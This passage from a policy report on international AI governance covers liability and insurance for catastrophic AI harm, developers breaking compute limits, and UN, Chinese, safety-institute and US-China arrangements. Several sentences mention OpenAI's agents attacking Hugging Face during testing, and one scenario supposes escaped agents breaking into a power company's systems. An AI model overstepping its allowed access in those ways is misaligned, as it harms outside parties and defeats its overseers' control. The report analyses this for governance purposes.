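If a state remained liable for an AI model forever, as a launching state does for a satellite, it would have to pay for harm caused by copies of published weights that it could neither find nor control. Many governments would respond by forbidding developers to publish weights. If governments instead exempted published models from liability, victims would have no claim for harm from a large class of AI systems.

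Compulsory insurance would help ensure that victims were compensated. It would also give insurers a reason to demand safety measures before a developer trained or released a model. American law requires launch companies to insure against the maximum probable loss to third parties, up to $500 million. Insurers can price that risk because they have records of thousands of launches, but they have nothing comparable for catastrophic AI accidents. Audits could supply some of the missing information, but the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would give them less reason to be careful.

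Insurance and liability work worst for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but since the company cannot lose more than it owns, its own expected loss is only $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the expected damage. It would not choose to spend $1 billion a year to remove the danger, even though doing so would save everyone else about $10 billion a year.

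If the law made the company insure for $500 billion, which is probably more than half the capital of all the world's reinsurers, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. That's ten times the earlier figure but still too little to make the safety measure worthwhile to the company. Making the company's government liable would raise the sum available, but $10 trillion is about two years of American federal revenue, and no claims commission could make the United States pay it.

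Some lawyers propose making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. This could improve developers' incentives while they are still able to pay, provided that some smaller accidents come first. Compensation would be useless after a harm that killed most of humanity, so governments would have to prevent the activity instead. Home-state responsibility can support prevention because it requires states to authorise and supervise the activity, though its duty to pay adds little in such a case.

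### Two developers who break the rules

Suppose Canada has joined whichever arrangement applies, and a Canadian developer secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds every numerical limit in these proposals. Under the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, the training run needs about 58,400 chips for 100 days and draws about 58 MW. Then suppose a developer in a country that has refused to join does the same.

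| Arrangement | If the developer is in Canada | If the developer is in the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Canada's regulator penalises it. If Canada does nothing, the IAIO can withdraw its certificate | Members refuse the country's AI products and may stop chip exports |
| Agency and chip agreement | Canada stops the run. If it refuses, it can lose its certificate and its chip imports | Suppliers refuse to sell the country new chips |
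| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes order a pause and Canada enforces it | The institutes' order has no legal force there |
| American and Chinese ban | Canada shuts the site down. The council can organise pressure if it refuses | Members impose sanctions and may eventually use force |
| Home-state responsibility | Canada has broken its duty to supervise and owes compensation for harm abroad | The holdout owes nothing under the treaty |

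Satellites would probably find the Canadian site but could not show what the chips were doing. If the developer rented the chips, the data centre might report it. If the developer owned them, the first warning would more likely come from an employee or from officials who compared its chip purchases with its declared work. Most of these arrangements allow the developer to own the chips, so someone has to discover the prohibited run within 100 days. Under the ban, keeping so many chips at an unmonitored site is itself a violation, so inspectors could act before training began.

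In every case, Canadian police or regulators would be the ones to stop the run. They could seize the computers and any copies of the weights in Canada, but copies might already be abroad if the run were discovered late. Pressure from other members would matter mainly if the Canadian government had known about the run or wanted to keep the model.

The holdout's government may have approved its developer's training run, and other countries would probably have to rely on intelligence to learn of the run. A ban on new chips would not interrupt it, because the developer already has the chips it needs. The threat of losing export markets might persuade a government that hoped to sell the model, but would have little effect on one that wanted the model for its armed forces.

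Only the agreement led by the United States and China contains a plan for stopping such a government before it finishes. Its members could sabotage or bomb the data centre, at the risk of starting a war. A holdout with nuclear weapons might reasonably expect the members not to try.

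## What can the AI bodies that governments have created do?

The international AI bodies that governments have created so far collect evidence, bring officials together and help countries build their own expertise. None of them can enter a data centre, stop a training run or penalise a country.

The UN has two AI bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. China and its partners have founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Another network links national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for their governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

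| Body | Are the leading AI states in it? | Can it obtain information? | Can it set rules? | What does a member lose by breaking them? | Who can block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Its members are experts; China voted for them and the United States against | Only existing research and what others volunteer | No | Nothing | No single government could block the appointments |
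| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members, but the United States objects to it | Only what governments choose to share | No | Nothing | It takes no binding decisions |
| WAICO | China only | Probably only what members share | Probably only voluntary ones | No known penalty | Official accounts give no voting rules |
| Safety institute network | The United States, but not China | Test results that developers and members agree to share | No, but members compare testing methods | Nothing | Each institute decides for itself |
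| US-China dialogue and channel | Both | Only what each government chooses to report | Only if both agree | The other's cooperation | Either government |

### The UN panel and dialogue

The General Assembly decided to create the panel and the dialogue in 2025. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Under COPUOS's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments.

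UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members after UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for them, as did China and Russia.

The panel assesses existing research and publishes an annual report, but it cannot make a company hand over logs or test results. Its first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the brief described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR had published their own accounts almost four weeks earlier. Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by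 Finland* (2026)), but he can do little more than encourage them. The panel's work may still be valuable to governments with few AI experts, since its assessments come from neither a developer nor a rival state.

In November 2026 Russia put forward a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue, and the vote was much closer. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, and China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru.

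The full Assembly is due to take the final vote in December, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

The text calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026)). The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Many of the governments that opposed the text had supported the panel in February, so the result is weak evidence that they have turned against the panel. As a General Assembly resolution, the text would not bind them.

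A lack of money also limits what the dialogue can do for poorer countries. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the funds for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second session.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African states. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and the total later reached 38. In November, China became the first signatory to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

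Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but that date may apply only to Russia, because the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect the same day.

WAICO's members are supposed to exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. The Chinese and Russian summaries of the agreement list no inspections, binding standards or penalties. A member that ignored WAICO's advice would therefore probably lose little except goodwill.

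That could change if China used WAICO to supply members with models, equipment and training. They would then have something to lose, as airlines do when a large market threatens to shut them out. But China, rather than the organisation, would hold that leverage, and the other members would have no similar leverage over China. WAICO also lacks the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could cut off the supply of advanced chips or the machines that make them.

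### The network of safety institutes

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes, but no Chinese institute. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which accurately describes its work.

In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how far their methods agreed. Agreement on methods matters because governments that cannot agree on how to measure a danger will struggle to agree on a limit. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need access to anything secret.

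The network's members need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the network cannot order a company to cooperate. But some members have tested frontier models before release, so the network probably has access to more expertise on them than the other bodies do. That expertise does not give members control over the models. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5, but the United States still cut off British users in June.

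### The American and Chinese channel

The US-China arrangement is the only one in the table that both leading AI states have fully accepted. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced an AI dialogue, which was to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

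Trump ruled out going much further. He told reporters that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for it.

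Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over chips when they met. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect that day, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

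Even a poorly defined channel could help with some accidents. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company's computers. The Chinese government might mistake this for a deliberate attack, so both governments would gain from a quick explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

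There is less incentive to report trouble caused by the agents if China has not noticed it, because a report would embarrass the American company and might reveal a weakness that Chinese spies could use. Without a duty to report, a channel will probably carry few such messages. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

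### What other governments want

Countries outside this arrangement have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists three of the signatory countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, among WAICO's founders, so governments can take part in both.

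The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

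The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Testing before release would not prevent every accident, because accidents can also happen during tests, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories are pursuing the wrong solution. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could use existing laws against AI companies and their executives now. He is right that this would be faster. The European Commission signed the Call and can fine developers under the AI Act, and the Dutch government,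 another signatory, can restrict exports of chipmaking machines. But the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the other signatories have no comparable leverage.

### How a framework convention adds rules later

Singapore has suggested a treaty that governments could build up in stages. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He also said that the world might need an institution to do some of what the ITU and the IAEA do.

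A framework convention usually requires governments to report on what they are doing and creates a regular conference where governments negotiate later protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty and binds only the governments that ratify it.

Governments can move quickly from a general convention to binding limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not limit any ozone-depleting chemicals, but governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did, only two years later. The main weakness of this approach is that a country can join the convention and later reject the limits. The United States joined the climate convention in 1992 and helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets, but never ratified the protocol. The United States and China could likewise join an AI convention without either accepting a limit on its developers.

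A procedure in the Montreal Protocol could be useful for AI. A two-thirds vote of the parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every party six months after official notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

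As algorithms improved, an AI protocol could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A new kind of rule, such as a restriction on algorithm research, would still need an amendment. But the United States and China would probably refuse to join a protocol that let other countries tighten the limit over their objections. If each had a veto, either could keep an outdated threshold in place.

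The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty of this type, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It could not limit dangerous training runs without substantial new rules.

### The argument over global rules

American officials object to UN governance of AI on grounds of sovereignty. In February their representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also refused to give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it,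 according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and describes AI as an international public good. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to CNews, he accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

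Supporters of global rules point out that AI can harm countries that have no control over its development. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI makes states depend on each other in a way that no state can govern alone. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, wants them to have a fair part in writing the rules. Balakrishnan compared common rules to traffic lights, which let people drive fast because everyone understands them the same way.

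The traffic-light comparison works for incident reports and testing methods, where the problem is mostly coordination. It works less well for a limit on training, because a developer could gain by breaking it.

Each government's position also suits its interests. The United States leads in AI, so a limit would restrain it most. China would benefit from easier access to foreign technology, and the published accounts of WAICO and the Shenzhen meeting include no Chinese commitment to admit inspectors. Smaller countries have little to give up and could gain a say over companies they cannot regulate.

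The American worry about authoritarian influence has some basis, since a Russian text co-sponsored by North Korea and Belarus won a committee vote over Western objections. That is a good argument against letting a simple majority of UN members write binding AI rules, but a weaker one against creating a smaller body with weighted votes or sharing incident reports. The United States has already agreed in principle to share such reports with China. The Security Council could impose binding rules on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.
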